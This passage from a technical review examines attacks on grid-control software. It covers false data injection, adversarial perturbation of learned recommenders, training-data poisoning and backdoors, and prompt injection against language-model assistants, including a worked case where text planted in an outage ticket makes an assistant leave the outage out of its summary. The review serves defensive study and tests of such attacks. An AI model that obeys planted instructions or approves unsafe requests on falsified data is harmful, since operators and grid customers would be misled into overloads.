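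The researchers then assumed an attacker who knew every detail of the control centre's software. Even with load changes of up to 90 per cent, this attacker could not overload any line while the grid was intact. Overloads appeared only after another component failed. Of 25 lines that would come close to their limits after such a failure, the attacker could overload eight, by at most 11 per cent in the main set of tests. One of these attacks required false values for 250 load buses and control of measurements across more than 800 buses, almost half of the grid. Chu and colleagues add that an attacker able to cause the necessary line failure could simply disconnect several lines instead of using false data.

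These results are less reassuring for a grid recommender, because a possible overload after a single failure already counts as congestion. In one of the simulated attacks, the operator's software showed every line within its limit after any single failure, while the true flow on one line would have reached 112 per cent of its limit. A recommender using the same data would miss this congestion, which it is meant to relieve. The large margin in the Texas simulation also came from the N-1 rule, which the standard Grid2Op environment does not enforce. An agent trained in that environment may load lines more heavily and leave less room for error.

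Mistakes cost more when the grid is heavily loaded, because the cheapest plants are already running and any additional output comes from more expensive ones. In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Energy Storage Facility*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied this effect with data from Texas by altering the past loads and temperatures that a neural network used to forecast demand. Alterations of up to 5 per cent raised the cost of generation over three months by about 17 per cent. In a separate test with 3 per cent alterations, the most vulnerable hours were concentrated in the daily peak between 11:00 and 19:00, while a few hours became cheaper. The attacker had full knowledge of the forecasting model. The simulation ignored line limits, so the extra cost came entirely from scheduling the wrong amount of generation, and congestion could add to it.

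### False lists of dangerous failures

The control centre's contingency analysis program simulates the loss of components one at a time and lists each failure that would overload a line, along with the line affected. The dispatch software then adds a restriction for each entry.

*False Data Injection Attacks on Contingency Analysis* (Kang, Joo and Choi, 2018) describes how false readings could remove entries from this list or add new ones without triggering the residual test. A missing entry hides a real risk, while an invented one can force the operator to pay for unneeded redispatch. The paper uses a 14-bus grid to illustrate how either change can distort electricity prices.

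Small errors in flow readings matter because they can add up when a line fails. In the earlier two-line example, readings of 45 MW instead of 60 MW understate the flow on each line by 15 MW, but they understate the calculated flow on the remaining line after a failure by 30 MW.

In *CHIMERA*, Liu, Hu and colleagues measured how sensitive the list can be, using a 14-bus grid with load data from New York and a neural network in place of a conventional state estimator. Their attacks shifted the estimated voltages and angles by only 0.54 per cent on average, but changed the number of dangerous single failures identified in 53.5 per cent of cases. With an estimator that also used the grid's physical equations and changes over time, the share fell to 22.69 per cent. The 53.5 per cent figure partly reflects the simple neural network's poor accuracy, since even without an attack it found the correct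 number of dangerous failures in only 46.5 per cent of cases.

### Prices and trading profits

Many electricity markets, including those of Texas and New York, set a locational price at each bus, which is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there. If no line is congested and losses are ignored, all buses have the same price. Congestion makes the prices differ because the cheapest plant can no longer supply everyone.

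In the needless-action example, the false congestion raises the price at bus 2 by 40 euros, the extra cost of the local plant. The price at bus 3 rises by 80 euros, because supplying one more megawatt there without adding to the flow on line 1–3 requires 2 MW more from the plant at bus 2 and 1 MW less from the plant at bus 1. If all consumers pay these prices, they pay 9,600 euros an hour more for the 60 MW used at bus 2 and the 90 MW used at bus 3. Only 600 euros of this covers the extra cost of generation, and the rest goes to whoever receives the market's congestion income.

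Someone who can predict such price changes can trade on them. In *False Data Injection Attacks in Electricity Markets*, Xie, Mo and Sinopoli (2010) described this risk for virtual bidding, in which traders buy or sell power a day ahead and reverse the trade at the real-time price, without producing or consuming any. Their longer 2011 article showed on a 14-bus grid how undetected false data could bring an attacker consistent profits. Power plant owners may have a similar motive. In *Financially Motivated FDI on SCED in Real-Time Electricity Markets*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues consider a corrupt owner who alters the meter readings behind short-term load forecasts to influence dispatch. Attackers seeking profit have good reason to avoid a blackout and keep their changes small, since they profit only as long as nobody notices.

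*Impact of Data Quality on Real-Time Locational Marginal Price* (Jia, Kim and colleagues, 2012) analyzes when false data changes prices. Each combination of congested lines has its own set of prices, so a false reading changes prices only if it makes an uncongested line appear congested or the reverse. Similarly, a false reading in the three-bus example changes the recommender's advice only near the 85 MW limit. In the paper's simulations, false meter readings had less influence on a 118-bus grid than on a 14-bus grid.

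False switch positions did more harm. The simulated attacker made connected lines appear disconnected, which changed prices by an average of 66.1 per cent on the 14-bus grid and 22.4 per cent on the 118-bus grid in the simplified DC model. With AC state estimation, the average changes were 95.4 and 76.9 per cent.

A false switch position changes both the estimated flows and the software's model of how the grid will respond to an action. If line 2–3 in the three-bus network appeared to be open, a recommender would calculate that switching off 15 MW at bus 2 and replacing it from bus 1 would not change the flow on line 1–3. In reality, it would add 5 MW to that line. This is a particular concern for recommenders that propose switching, because they need accurate data on the current connections to evaluate a new arrangement.

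*Learning-Based Stealthy Load Redistribution Attacks for Market Price Manipulation in Smart Grids* (Anwar and Mahmood, 2026), the newest market study, starts with a 14-bus grid that has no congestion and equal prices everywhere. False load data made a line appear overloaded, the software redispatched plants to relieve it, and prices at the buses diverged. Most of the simulated attacks passed the residual test with load changes of up to 20 per cent. The price differences were small, at most about 3 dollars per megawatt-hour in the published example.

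Most European markets set one price for a large zone. False congestion within a zone would cost money there mainly through unnecessary redispatch.

### What limits the damage

Protection relays measure the current on a line directly, so they can still disconnect an overloaded line when the data sent to the control centre is false. But if a relay opened line 1–3 after the worsened overload in the example, line 1–2 would have to carry all 165 MW from the plant at bus 1. *A Taxonomy of Data Attacks in Power Systems* warns that several such trips could lead to widespread load shedding if nobody intervenes quickly. Chu and colleagues consider this unlikely after the small overloads in their simulations, because a line takes time to heat up and the operator may repair the original failure first.

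Operators also know roughly how much power each area normally uses. *A Verifiable Framework for Cyber-Physical Attacks and Countermeasures* (2021) uses the size of the false load change to measure how easily the control centre could detect an attack. In the missed-overload example, the load at bus 2 appears to double from 30 to 60 MW, which an attentive operator should question. If the attacker had to keep every load within 20 per cent of its true value, only 6 MW could appear to move from bus 3 to bus 2. That would lower the reported flow on line 1–3 only from 90 to 88 MW, and the overload would remain visible. This protection is weaker where loads vary widely from hour to hour or where operators have little experience of normal loads.

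The next set of measurements limits the damage further, unless the attacker can falsify it too. Once the overload worsens, accurate readings would show 95 MW on line 1–3 instead of the predicted 85 MW. Repeating the old false readings would not hide the overload, because they imply that the plant at bus 1 produces 150 MW, while its meter now shows 165 MW. The attacker would have to adjust the false readings to match the new dispatch. In the AC simulation by Liang and colleagues, the overload lasted as long as the attacker kept supplying false data and the grid's configuration stayed the same.

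Quick correction also limits the cost of a needless action. If correct readings return after 15 minutes and the plants can immediately go back to their previous output, the action in the example wastes 150 euros. Redispatch often takes longer to arrange and reverse, so the actual cost could be higher. With a day-ahead tool, the correction may come only after the operator has committed plants to the wrong schedule.

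## How much do learned recommenders degrade when their inputs are altered?

Conventional dispatch software that receives false data still gives sensible advice for the grid those data describe. A learned recommender can also fail when a change too small to matter physically tips it towards a different action. In simulations, altered inputs have reduced performance by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 70 per cent. Much of the difference seems to come from how the attacker chooses which values to alter, and when.

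### Why a small change can alter the advice

A learned policy typically gives every available action a score and recommends the action with the highest score. Suppose splitting a substation scores 1 point higher than doing nothing. The recommender reads 100 values, and a 1 per cent change in any one of them raises or lowers this 1-point lead by 0.02 points, which is too little to change the recommendation. But if an attacker changes all 100 values by 1 per cent, each in the direction that shrinks the lead, the lead falls by 2 points and the recommendation changes. Random errors of the same size mostly cancel out, and their combined effect is typically about 0.02 × √100, or 0.2 points, which is not enough to change the recommendation.

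To find the harmful directions, the attacker needs the gradient, a list of slopes that show how the score responds to each input. An attacker with a copy of the neural network can calculate it exactly, which researchers call a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the output, and estimates each slope from two queries:

gᵢ ≈ [L(s + h·eᵢ) − L(s − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

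Here L is the quantity the attacker wants to change, s is the list of inputs, h is a small step, and eᵢ is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The fast gradient sign method then moves every input once, by the full amount allowed, in the harmful direction. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and pulls back any value that exceeds the limit.

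An optimiser's advice can also change abruptly, as it did in the three-bus example when the reported flow on line 1–3 crossed the 85 MW limit. But that threshold has a physical meaning, and an operator can see when the grid is close to it. A neural network switches between actions at boundaries set by training, which may be far from any physical limit. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* points out that standard reinforcement learning does not build line limits into the policy, and only penalises the agent for breaking them during training. The same study found that a topology agent's best few actions had very similar scores, so small changes could easily reorder them.

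### Why grid data leave less room than images

Much of the research on these attacks concerns image recognition. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neural network that classifies a 2,000-by-1,000-pixel picture of a red traffic light as green after one pixel is changed. Unlike the pixels in an image, grid readings are tied to one another by physical laws.

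The three-bus network shows how much this can restrict an attacker. Its flows must satisfy P12 + P23 = P13. Suppose the most harmful change is to raise the readings on lines 1–2 and 2–3 by 5 MW each and lower the reading on line 1–3 by 5 MW. The readings then break the rule by 15 MW, and J rises to 75. Scaling the change down does not make it consistent, and the attacker keeps none of its effect. If the most harmful change is instead to raise all three readings by 5 MW, the attacker can keep most of the effect, because the nearest consistent change raises the readings by 3.3 MW on lines 1–2 and 2–3 and by 6.7 MW on line 1–3.

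Larger grids have more spare readings and restrict attackers more on average. On the 300-bus grid in the experiments by Liu, Ning and Reiter, 1,122 readings depended on 299 angles. An arbitrary change to those readings would shrink to about half its size once the attacker removed the inconsistent part. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2026) adds that an attacker can't realistically write to every sensor, so the altered readings must also fit the unaltered ones that reach the state estimator.

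Attackers are also constrained by time, because grid values usually change slowly and a sudden jump stands out. However, Zhang and colleagues note that the normal range of a grid value, unlike the fixed range of a pixel, shifts a lot with the season and the generation schedule. A fixed plausibility limit therefore has to be fairly wide. They also cite research in which power balance, equipment limits and bad-data checks made learned models for security assessment harder to fool.

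Most of the experiments below do not require the changed values to be consistent with one another, so they measure how sensitive a recommender is but do not show whether an attack would pass the residual test.

### Three perturbation agents on a 14-bus grid

Tjhay and colleagues ran the most detailed test of a topology recommender, using the 14-bus grid in Grid2Op. They tested the curriculum agent, a trained agent that Grid2Op offers as a baseline, and averaged results over 35 episodes of up to 28 days each (8,064 five-minute steps). Perturbation agents changed the generation, load and line-flow values that the recommender received. Every recommended action took effect without human review, so the test shows what would happen if an operator accepted all the advice.

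The random agent imitates faulty equipment. At each step it may start a new fault in one randomly chosen value. Tjhay and colleagues set the probability of this between 20 and 100 per cent. One fault in five sets the value to zero, as if the reading were missing, and the rest multiply it by a random positive factor. Faults last six steps, or half an hour, on average, so about six are active at any time at the highest probability.

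The gradient agent described earlier attacks at every step. It uses black-box queries and projected gradient descent to make the recommender's preferred action less attractive, while keeping each value within 10 per cent of the truth.

The third program, the learned attacker, is a reinforcement-learning agent that trains against the recommender to learn which alteration at which moment will most reduce the recommender's later performance. At each step it can do nothing, replace up to three values with zero or a very large number, or use the fast gradient sign method, again within 10 per cent, to push the recommender towards a particular action. There were too many possible combinations to learn from directly, so Tjhay and colleagues used a search heuristic to shortlist the most promising ones and grouped similar target actions.

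Each run was compared with one in which the recommender saw true data. The measures of robustness include the total reward, the number of steps before the grid failed, and the number of steps at which the recommender chose a different action. Another measure is the total reward divided by the number of actions, excluding steps at which the recommender did nothing. A low ratio means that the recommender switched more often to achieve the same result.

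Another measure gives each pair of original and changed actions a similarity score, the average of two parts:

C = ½ (c₁₂ + ½ĉ)(1/c₁ + 1/c₂)

V = ½ (v₁₂/v₁ + v₁₂/v₂)

In the first formula, c₁ and c₂ are the numbers of individual changes that the two actions make, such as connecting one end of a line to a certain busbar. The number of identical changes is c₁₂, and ĉ counts near matches, such as moving the same line end to a different busbar. V does the same for the substations that each action affects. For example, suppose each action makes two changes at the same substation, and they share one of those changes. C is then 0.5, V is 1 and the score is 0.75. Two actions with no substations in common score zero. The formula divides by the number of changes, so it is undefined if one action is to do nothing, and the paper does not explain how it handles this case.

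### How far the recommender's performance fell

| Perturbation agent | Changed actions per 1,000 steps | Similarity of changed actions | Reward and survival, compared with normal | Reward per action, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% chance per step | 6.1 | 0.005 | Above 90% | Much lower |
| Random, 100% chance per step | 33.7 | 0.004 | Not all above 90% | Much lower |
| Gradient | 1.7 | 0.240 | Above 90% | Above 120% |
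| Learned attacker | 53.4 | 0.025 | Below 30% | Below 30% |

The gradient agent changed the recommender's action about once every two days, and the learned attacker changed it about 15 times a day. Under the learned attacker, a run that would normally last 1,000 five-minute steps (about 3.5 days) ended in grid failure before step 300 (25 hours).

Random faults did little harm to the grid but made the recommender less efficient. With a 20 per cent chance of a new fault at each step, it survived for about 95 per cent of the normal time but took noticeably more actions to earn the same reward. In a control room, each extra action would be another proposal for operators to assess, so ordinary sensor trouble could add to their workload. The very low similarity scores suggest that many of these proposals would look quite unlike the usual advice.

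Under the gradient agent, the recommender must instead have acted less often, by roughly a sixth or more, because reward per action rose by more than 20 per cent while total reward did not rise noticeably. Tjhay and colleagues take this as a sign of resilience. It may be, but without the N-1 rule in Grid2Op, the reward might not reflect whether the actions the recommender did not take would have left a useful safety margin.

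The researchers looked for weak spots by scoring each input on how often an unusually large change to it coincided with a changed action. Several line flows and the load at one substation had high scores. These scores could help an operator decide which measurements to protect first. However, the gradient agent changes every value at once, so a high score for one reading does not prove that altering it alone would change the action.

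Recovery is harder to judge. Tjhay and colleagues measured how long the reward took to fall to its lowest point and then rise to its highest point after that. In one published stretch of a run with the gradient agent, the reward fell for about 190 steps (16 hours) and then rose for about 110 (9 hours). They also compared the true state of the grid with its state in an undisturbed run, using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the two lists of grid values have the same proportions. In one run with the learned attacker, the grid returned to its normal state about 20 steps after one disturbance but took about 200 steps after a smaller one. By this measure, the recovery phase lasted an average of 1,057 steps (more than three and a half days) with the learned attacker, compared with 452 for the gradient agent and about 290 to 340 for random faults.

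These averages are weaker evidence than the survival figures. Performance always has a highest point somewhere after its lowest, so the method yields a recovery time even if performance never returns to normal. Some of the differences in reward are also negative in the paper's text but positive in its table.

### Why the learned attacker did so much more damage

Unlike the gradient agent, the learned attacker could choose when to attack, steer the recommender towards a particular bad action and replace values completely. The published results do not separate the effects of these advantages, so they do not show how much damage the attacker could do under the 10 per cent limit alone.

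Ordinary plausibility checks might catch the crudest changes. If an attacker set the reading for line 1–3 in the three-bus network to zero, the remaining readings of 60 and 30 MW would still imply a flow of 90 MW, and J would be 2,700, far above the threshold of 3.84. A simple range check would reject a very large number. Tjhay and colleagues designed both hostile agents to represent manipulation that human experts would not notice, but they did not test the altered values on an operator or a bad-data detector. Their result shows that the recommender has serious weaknesses, but does not establish that an undetectable attack can exploit them.

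The harm seems to depend a good deal on which reading is altered and when, not only on how crude the false values are. The random agent at its highest setting also set readings to zero, with roughly one such fault active at any time, yet the grid survived for most of the normal period. The comparison is imperfect because the random agent never used very large numbers. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar point about learning agents in general. It criticises gradient attacks that treat every state alike, because they do not account for how a situation develops or for the weaknesses particular to each state.

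The gradient agent's poor results do not prove that changes of up to 10 per cent are harmless. The agent only makes the preferred action less attractive, and the runner-up may be nearly as good. Its similarity score of 0.240, far higher than the other agents' scores, fits this explanation. An attacker who looked for the worst available action at a critical moment could do more harm with changes of the same size.

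The test also covers only one recommender on one small grid, and an agent with a different design might have other weak spots. Tjhay and colleagues report averages without showing how much results varied across the 35 episodes.

### Critical moments and attacks by query

Experiments by Zheng and colleagues support the idea that timing matters. They altered the inputs of learned topology agents on a 14-bus and a 118-bus grid to minimise the agents' performance, and proposed several indices to identify the conditions in which the agents were likely to malfunction. Performance could fall significantly, especially when one of the indices had an abnormal value. A defender could use such an index to identify the hours in which recommendations need closer checking.

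Zheng and colleagues found more damage than the gradient agent caused on the 14-bus grid, though both studies used changes of up to 10 per cent. Their attacker had full knowledge of the neural network and directly targeted its performance. The attacked agents also differed between the studies, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of these factors.

*Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* assumes an attacker with much less knowledge. The attacker can see the state of the grid and query the agent, but does not know the agent's weights or the model of the grid. In an action distortion attack, the false inputs push the agent's output as far as possible from its normal choice. In a grid manipulation attack, they steer the physical grid towards a state the attacker has chosen, such as an overload on a particular line.

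The researchers first tried both attacks on voltage control, a task in which agents set the output of generators and storage. They allowed changes of 5 per cent. For comparison, they included a conventional controller that uses a DC model of the grid to plan ahead. The table gives the average reward over 200 test cases on a 39-bus grid, where values further below zero are worse:

| Controller | True data | Random noise | Action distortion attack |
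|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, with a grid model | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| Learned, PPO method | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| Learned, A2C method | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

The PPO agent scored better with random noise than with true data, which shows how much these results vary. The deliberate attack had a far larger effect, though much less on the conventional controller. This does not show that conventional tools are safe in general, because an attack that works against a neural network may not work against an optimiser. In the dispatch studies, attackers did considerable harm to optimisers with false loads designed for that purpose.

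In a 24-hour test of a grid manipulation attack on a 6-bus system, false data led a PPO agent to charge a battery during the daily peak, and one line stayed overloaded for more than 8 hours. Calculating the false inputs took less than half a second per step on average, fast enough for a recommender that works in five-minute steps.

On the topology task from the L2RPN competition, an action distortion attack cut the average reward from 202 to 42, while random noise cut it only to 169. The attack also cut the average number of steps survived from 17.9 to 4.9. The experiment shows that a black-box attack on a topology agent is possible, but it is weak evidence of how much a good recommender would degrade. Even with true data, this agent lasted only about 90 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 138 steps.

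Query access may also be harder to get than the study suggests. The tool would normally run inside the control centre, and each gradient estimate would require two queries per input. An attacker might avoid querying the tool by training a similar model and using it to prepare at least some of the false inputs. Wan and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Emergency Control*, report attacks that transfer between models, in tests on learned controllers that try to stabilise a grid after a disturbance.

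### Larger grids and newer agents

Recent topology agents work on larger grids, but their developers have mostly tested them against physical disturbances. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, built an agent that acts only when the load on the most heavily used line passes a threshold. A second neural network predicts the risk of overload after each possible action, and the agent chooses from a shortlist of the safest ones. On the 118-bus grid, the shortlist contains 512 of the 73,357 possible actions.

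An opponent in the 118-bus test can disconnect up to three lines at each step, but the agent always sees what has happened. The agent survived for about a day and a half on average, or 435 of 2,017 steps. A standard learning agent survived for 113 steps and a specialised competition entry for 718. Van der Sar and colleagues likewise found that agents struggled against an opponent that attacks lines, even on the 14-bus grid. Agents often fail even with correct data, so tests with false data on larger grids will have to account for those failures.

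Dogoulis and Cordy did not test false observations, but the agent's design suggests two effects. An attacker who keeps every reported line load below the threshold would stop the agent from acting, while one false reading above it would be enough to make the agent look for an action. The network that predicts overloads uses the same observations, so it would not provide an independent check.

Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, tested false observations more directly, on a local distribution grid. They attacked a learned voltage controller on a 123-bus grid, with full access to its neural network. Over 50 simulated days with hourly decisions, voltage violations rose from 650 with true data to 3,000 under the single-step fast gradient sign method and 5,437 under projected gradient descent. The single-step attack reduced the controller's reward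 more despite causing fewer violations, so ranking the attacks by reward alone would not have identified the one that was worse for customers' voltage.

Chung and Zhang let the attacker shift each voltage reading by up to 10 per cent of the nominal value, while the permitted band extends only 5 per cent either side of nominal. A normal voltage could so appear well outside the band, which would normally attract an operator's attention. When they repeated the stronger attack on a version of the controller trained on such attacks, there were no violations.

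Ordinary measurement noise is much less of a problem, according to *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* by Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026). They used the layout of a real German low-voltage grid, with simulated future demand from electric cars and heat pumps. Their system could see and control only a tenth of the connection points. A classifier detected whether any limit had been broken, and a learned agent then reduced generation or consumption. The system removed 98.9 per cent of the total violation with accurate readings and 98.8 per cent with realistic random noise.

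Modest errors in the grid model used for training did more damage than noise in the live readings. Hoppe and colleagues trained a second version on a model in which the electrical properties of each line were wrong by random amounts, typically around 5 per cent. Tested on the correct grid, this version removed only 79.6 per cent of the total violation. The classifier missed 119 cases with a violation instead of 4, so in many of them the agent could not act. These tests did not involve an attacker.

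### False data during training

In data poisoning, an attacker chooses false training examples so that a policy trained on them will perform as badly as possible. The damage can last until someone retrains the policy on clean data.

Researchers have studied poisoned training data much less than attacks on live inputs. In *Data Poisoning*, Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) attribute the gap to a common assumption that training is secure. They describe one of the few studies on tools for grid operation, which looked at a learning agent that sets electricity prices. Poisoned training data could stop the agent from learning, make it lose money or increase peak demand.

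*Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (Agah, Li and Mohammadi, 2025) reports a later experiment that poisoned three learned substitutes for dispatch software on a 200-bus grid. All three then proposed noticeably worse generation schedules. Two began to break the grid's limits. One of these had learned to respect the limits only through penalties, and the other corrected its proposals in a fixed number of steps. The third method converts every output into a schedule that satisfies the limits, so its schedules stayed within them but were no longer close to the cheapest.

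The attack was very strong because the attacker could change each load value in the training data by up to 75 per cent and knew the data and the rough design of the neural networks. The researchers argue that such changes would be hard to notice because most of the values were small, but nobody tested this with real operators. Each method also learned from only 200 examples, so the size of the effect may differ in a tool with far more training data.

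A subtler form of poisoning plants a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a particular pattern appears in its input. *SleeperNets* (2024) shows how an attacker can do this to a reinforcement-learning agent by manipulating its rewards during training. The agent still learns its normal task almost perfectly, so good results on ordinary test days would not reveal the backdoor. *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization* (2022) applies the idea to a model that locates grid faults. The attacker altered only a small share of the training examples, and the trigger pattern obeyed the physical laws of the grid. Neither study tested a recommender for congestion.

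Most agents in Grid2Op learn in a simulator, so an attacker in the field has little influence over their training. Training is more exposed when developers use records from real operation. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes a method for distribution grids that learns a switching policy entirely from a fixed set of historical operating data. This avoids risky experiments on a live grid, but the policy can be no more reliable than the data it learns from.

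An attacker might not need separate access to the training data. If false live readings go unnoticed, the control centre stores them together with the actions operators took in response. In the earlier example of a worsened overload, the archive would show a line at 80 MW and a decision to switch off the local plant, with nothing to indicate that the line really carried 90 MW. A recommender later trained on many such records could learn to treat the mistake as good practice. Before retraining, the operator would have to work out when the false readings began and remove the affected records, including the actions based on them.

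## What can planted text do to a language-model assistant?

All the attacks described so far falsify numbers. An assistant built on a large language model also reads text, so anyone who can write in a ticket, a log or a supplier's document can influence its input. In a prompt injection, the model treats planted text as an instruction and may leave out a warning, skip a check or propose a harmful action. Only a few studies have tested prompt injection on grid tasks. The attacks succeeded almost every time against models from 2024 and rarely against current ones, though the tasks were different.

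### How text becomes an instruction

A language model receives its input as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a control-room assistant, the sequence might start with the developer's standing instructions and the operator's question, followed by the alarms, log entries, procedures, messages and calculation results that the software has retrieved. Zaboli and Hong describe models that read operator logs and images of control-room screens together with numerical data. Nothing in the sequence reliably separates commands from material the model should only read. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, calls this problem unresolved.

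*PIPETTE* (2026) contrasts indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in material the model retrieves, with a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker and asks for something harmful. A model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing the request. In an indirect injection, the operator's request is legitimate, so the model has to ignore the planted instruction and still use the rest of the document.

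Rafy lists equipment descriptions, vendor documents, tickets and alarm annotations as places in a control centre where text could be planted. In one example, a tampered work order instructs an assistant to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The resulting command is correctly formatted, so it would pass a format check.

Planting text takes much less preparation than a stealthy attack on measurements. The attacker needs only one text field that the assistant reads, not a grid model or a set of matching false readings, and no residual test checks the text.

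The effect of planted text is harder to predict, however. An attacker who adds Hc to the readings knows exactly how far the estimate will move, while the same sentence may affect one model and not another. Planted text is also easier for a person to recognise. An operator who opens the ticket may notice a sentence that makes no sense there, whereas a false reading of 80 MW looks like any other.

### From an outage ticket to a wrong summary

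Suppose line 1–3 in the three-bus network normally carries 90 MW and has a limit of 100 MW, and a crew is due to take line 2–3 out of service tomorrow. Line 1–3 would then have to carry all 120 MW that consumers draw at bus 3, so the planner should postpone the work or find another source of power there.

The outage ticket has a remarks field that an outside contractor can edit. An attacker uses the field to plant an instruction telling any software that summarises the ticket to leave out this outage. When the planner asks the assistant for a list of tomorrow's outages, the assistant retrieves the ticket, follows the planted instruction and produces a tidy summary that does not mention line 2–3.

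Every meter reading is accurate throughout, but the planner runs a power-flow calculation with all three lines in service, which correctly gives 90 MW for that grid. No one notices the mistake until the crew opens line 2–3 and live measurements show the overload.

A false remark that the crew had cancelled the work would have a similar effect, but it could also mislead a human reader. An assistant that repeated it would be summarising the ticket faithfully, so better resistance to prompt injection would not help. The planner would need to confirm the outage with the crew or in another record.

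### What tests on grid tasks have found

In *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid*, Li, Yang and Sun (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3. Newer models have since superseded all five. The models classified 423 short messages from public news by whether each reported an incident at a renewable energy facility. Without planted text, they were right 89 to 94 per cent of the time.

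The researchers then added a planted instruction to the end of every message. When told to answer "no", all five models missed every one of the roughly 200 real incidents. Their accuracy was still 52 per cent, because "no" was the right answer for the other messages. When told to answer "yes", four models complied almost every time, while Gemini 2.0 correctly rejected about a fifth of the unrelated messages. An instruction to reverse the answer reduced accuracy to between 34 and 43 per cent.

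The test favoured the attacker, who knew the tool's general purpose and the kind of answer it gave. The models' standing instructions also contained no warning about planted text. Sorting news reports is far simpler than advising on congestion, so these figures show that the weakness existed but not how often it would affect a control-room assistant.

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes the prototype closest to a control-room assistant. The prototype is connected to a model of the Greek transmission grid and chooses among nine approved tools that retrieve data, run simulations and start forecasts. A separate control layer checks every request the language model makes.

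Mylonas and colleagues ran 118 tasks three times with each of four small open models: Mistral-Nemo 12B, gpt-oss 20B, Qwen2.5 32B and Command-R 35B. All four were well behind the leading models by 2026. The layer blocked unapproved tools and actions in all 1,416 runs. Only one of the 14 adversarial tasks hid an instruction in grid data, in an equipment description, and it accounts for 12 of the runs. The planted text did not trigger an unauthorised action in those 12 runs, but the researchers did not measure how often it distorted the assistant's written explanation.

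Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, ran the only one of these tests to use current models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5). The models acted as the assistant for a simulated 123-bus distribution grid with 26 solar systems. The assistant handled requests from groups of solar systems to export more power, which can push the local voltage above its limit. It could approve a request in full or in part, reject it or pass it to a human. It could also run a state estimation, use a grid model to predict a request's effect, read up to 12 customer meters and try out part of the increase.

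Xia's attacker falsified the data from the solar systems so that the state estimate showed room for the extra power. The customer meters used a separate channel that the attacker could not alter. In some runs, the assistant also received a note from an aggregator, a company that manages many small solar systems, saying that verification was unnecessary. Xia also tested requests where nobody had attacked the data but the grid records listed a solar system on the wrong one of the three electrical phases.

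The table shows how many unsafe requests led to a voltage violation. The simple script always uses the estimate and the grid model without checking them. The checking rules are written instructions for verifying a request.

| Who decides | False data (29 unsafe requests) | False data and note (29) | Wrong phase records (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple script | 29 | 29 | 13 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
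| Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Haiku 5.5 with checking rules | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sonnet 5.5 with checking rules | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Opus 5.5 with checking rules | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Without the note, the models usually compared the estimate with the customer meters unprompted and noticed the discrepancy. With the note, Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading any meters. Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters, all at the solar systems that had made the request and none where the grid model predicted the largest voltage rise. The note was harmful because it discouraged the check that would have exposed the false data, so an attacker would need both the note and the false data.

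These samples are so small that even Opus's result of zero in 29 is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10 per cent. Xia's attackers did not adapt their methods to the models' checks. No human operator took part in any of the three studies, so they do not show how often a person would notice a misleading summary and reject it.

### Who uses these assistants, and can they act?

There is little public information about how utilities use language-model assistants. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory report (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), names Dairyland Power Cooperative in the United States, whose private assistant, VoltWrite, is also available to other rural cooperatives. In the report's example, field inspectors use VoltWrite through augmented-reality glasses, which is a very different task from recommending remedial actions in a control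 room. Running the model privately avoids sending grid data to a public service, but planted text can still arrive inside a document.

T&D World's *7 AI Threats Utilities and Co-ops Are Not Ready For* reports that utilities, none of which it names, are deploying language models to help operators look up procedures, summarise switching protocols and work through restoration after an outage. It recommends that a qualified operator approve every AI recommendation that affects switching or restoration.

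Some research prototypes can do more than advise, at least in simulation. Rafy's survey lists GAIA, PowerAgent, Grid-Agent and GridMind as able to execute actions, and ChatGrid as limited to displaying data and answering questions. The Greek prototype has no tool for operating grid equipment. It requires approval only for a simulated line outage and two kinds of forecast.

### How well do the proposed defences work?

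Developers can give the model rules for checking its evidence, as Xia did. No model with these rules approved an unsafe request because of the planted note. When the phase records were wrong, however, violations fell for Haiku and rose for Sonnet and Opus, although the differences are too small to be conclusive. Xia explains that rules short enough to fit in a prompt are cruder than proper statistical tests.

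*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that software outside the model must enforce the rules on who may give instructions. The Greek prototype does this for actions. The language model can only request a tool or give a final answer, and the control layer never treats retrieved text as a command. But the model still reads that text, so the text can influence the explanation it writes. In the outage example, ordinary software could extract the line and dates from fixed fields and withhold the remarks from the model. This would stop the attack, but the assistant would also miss any genuine warning in the remarks.

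Filters that search for suspicious wording are a weaker defense. *LogJack* (2026), which tested planted text in cloud-computing logs, found that scanners missed the text because the log format disguised it.

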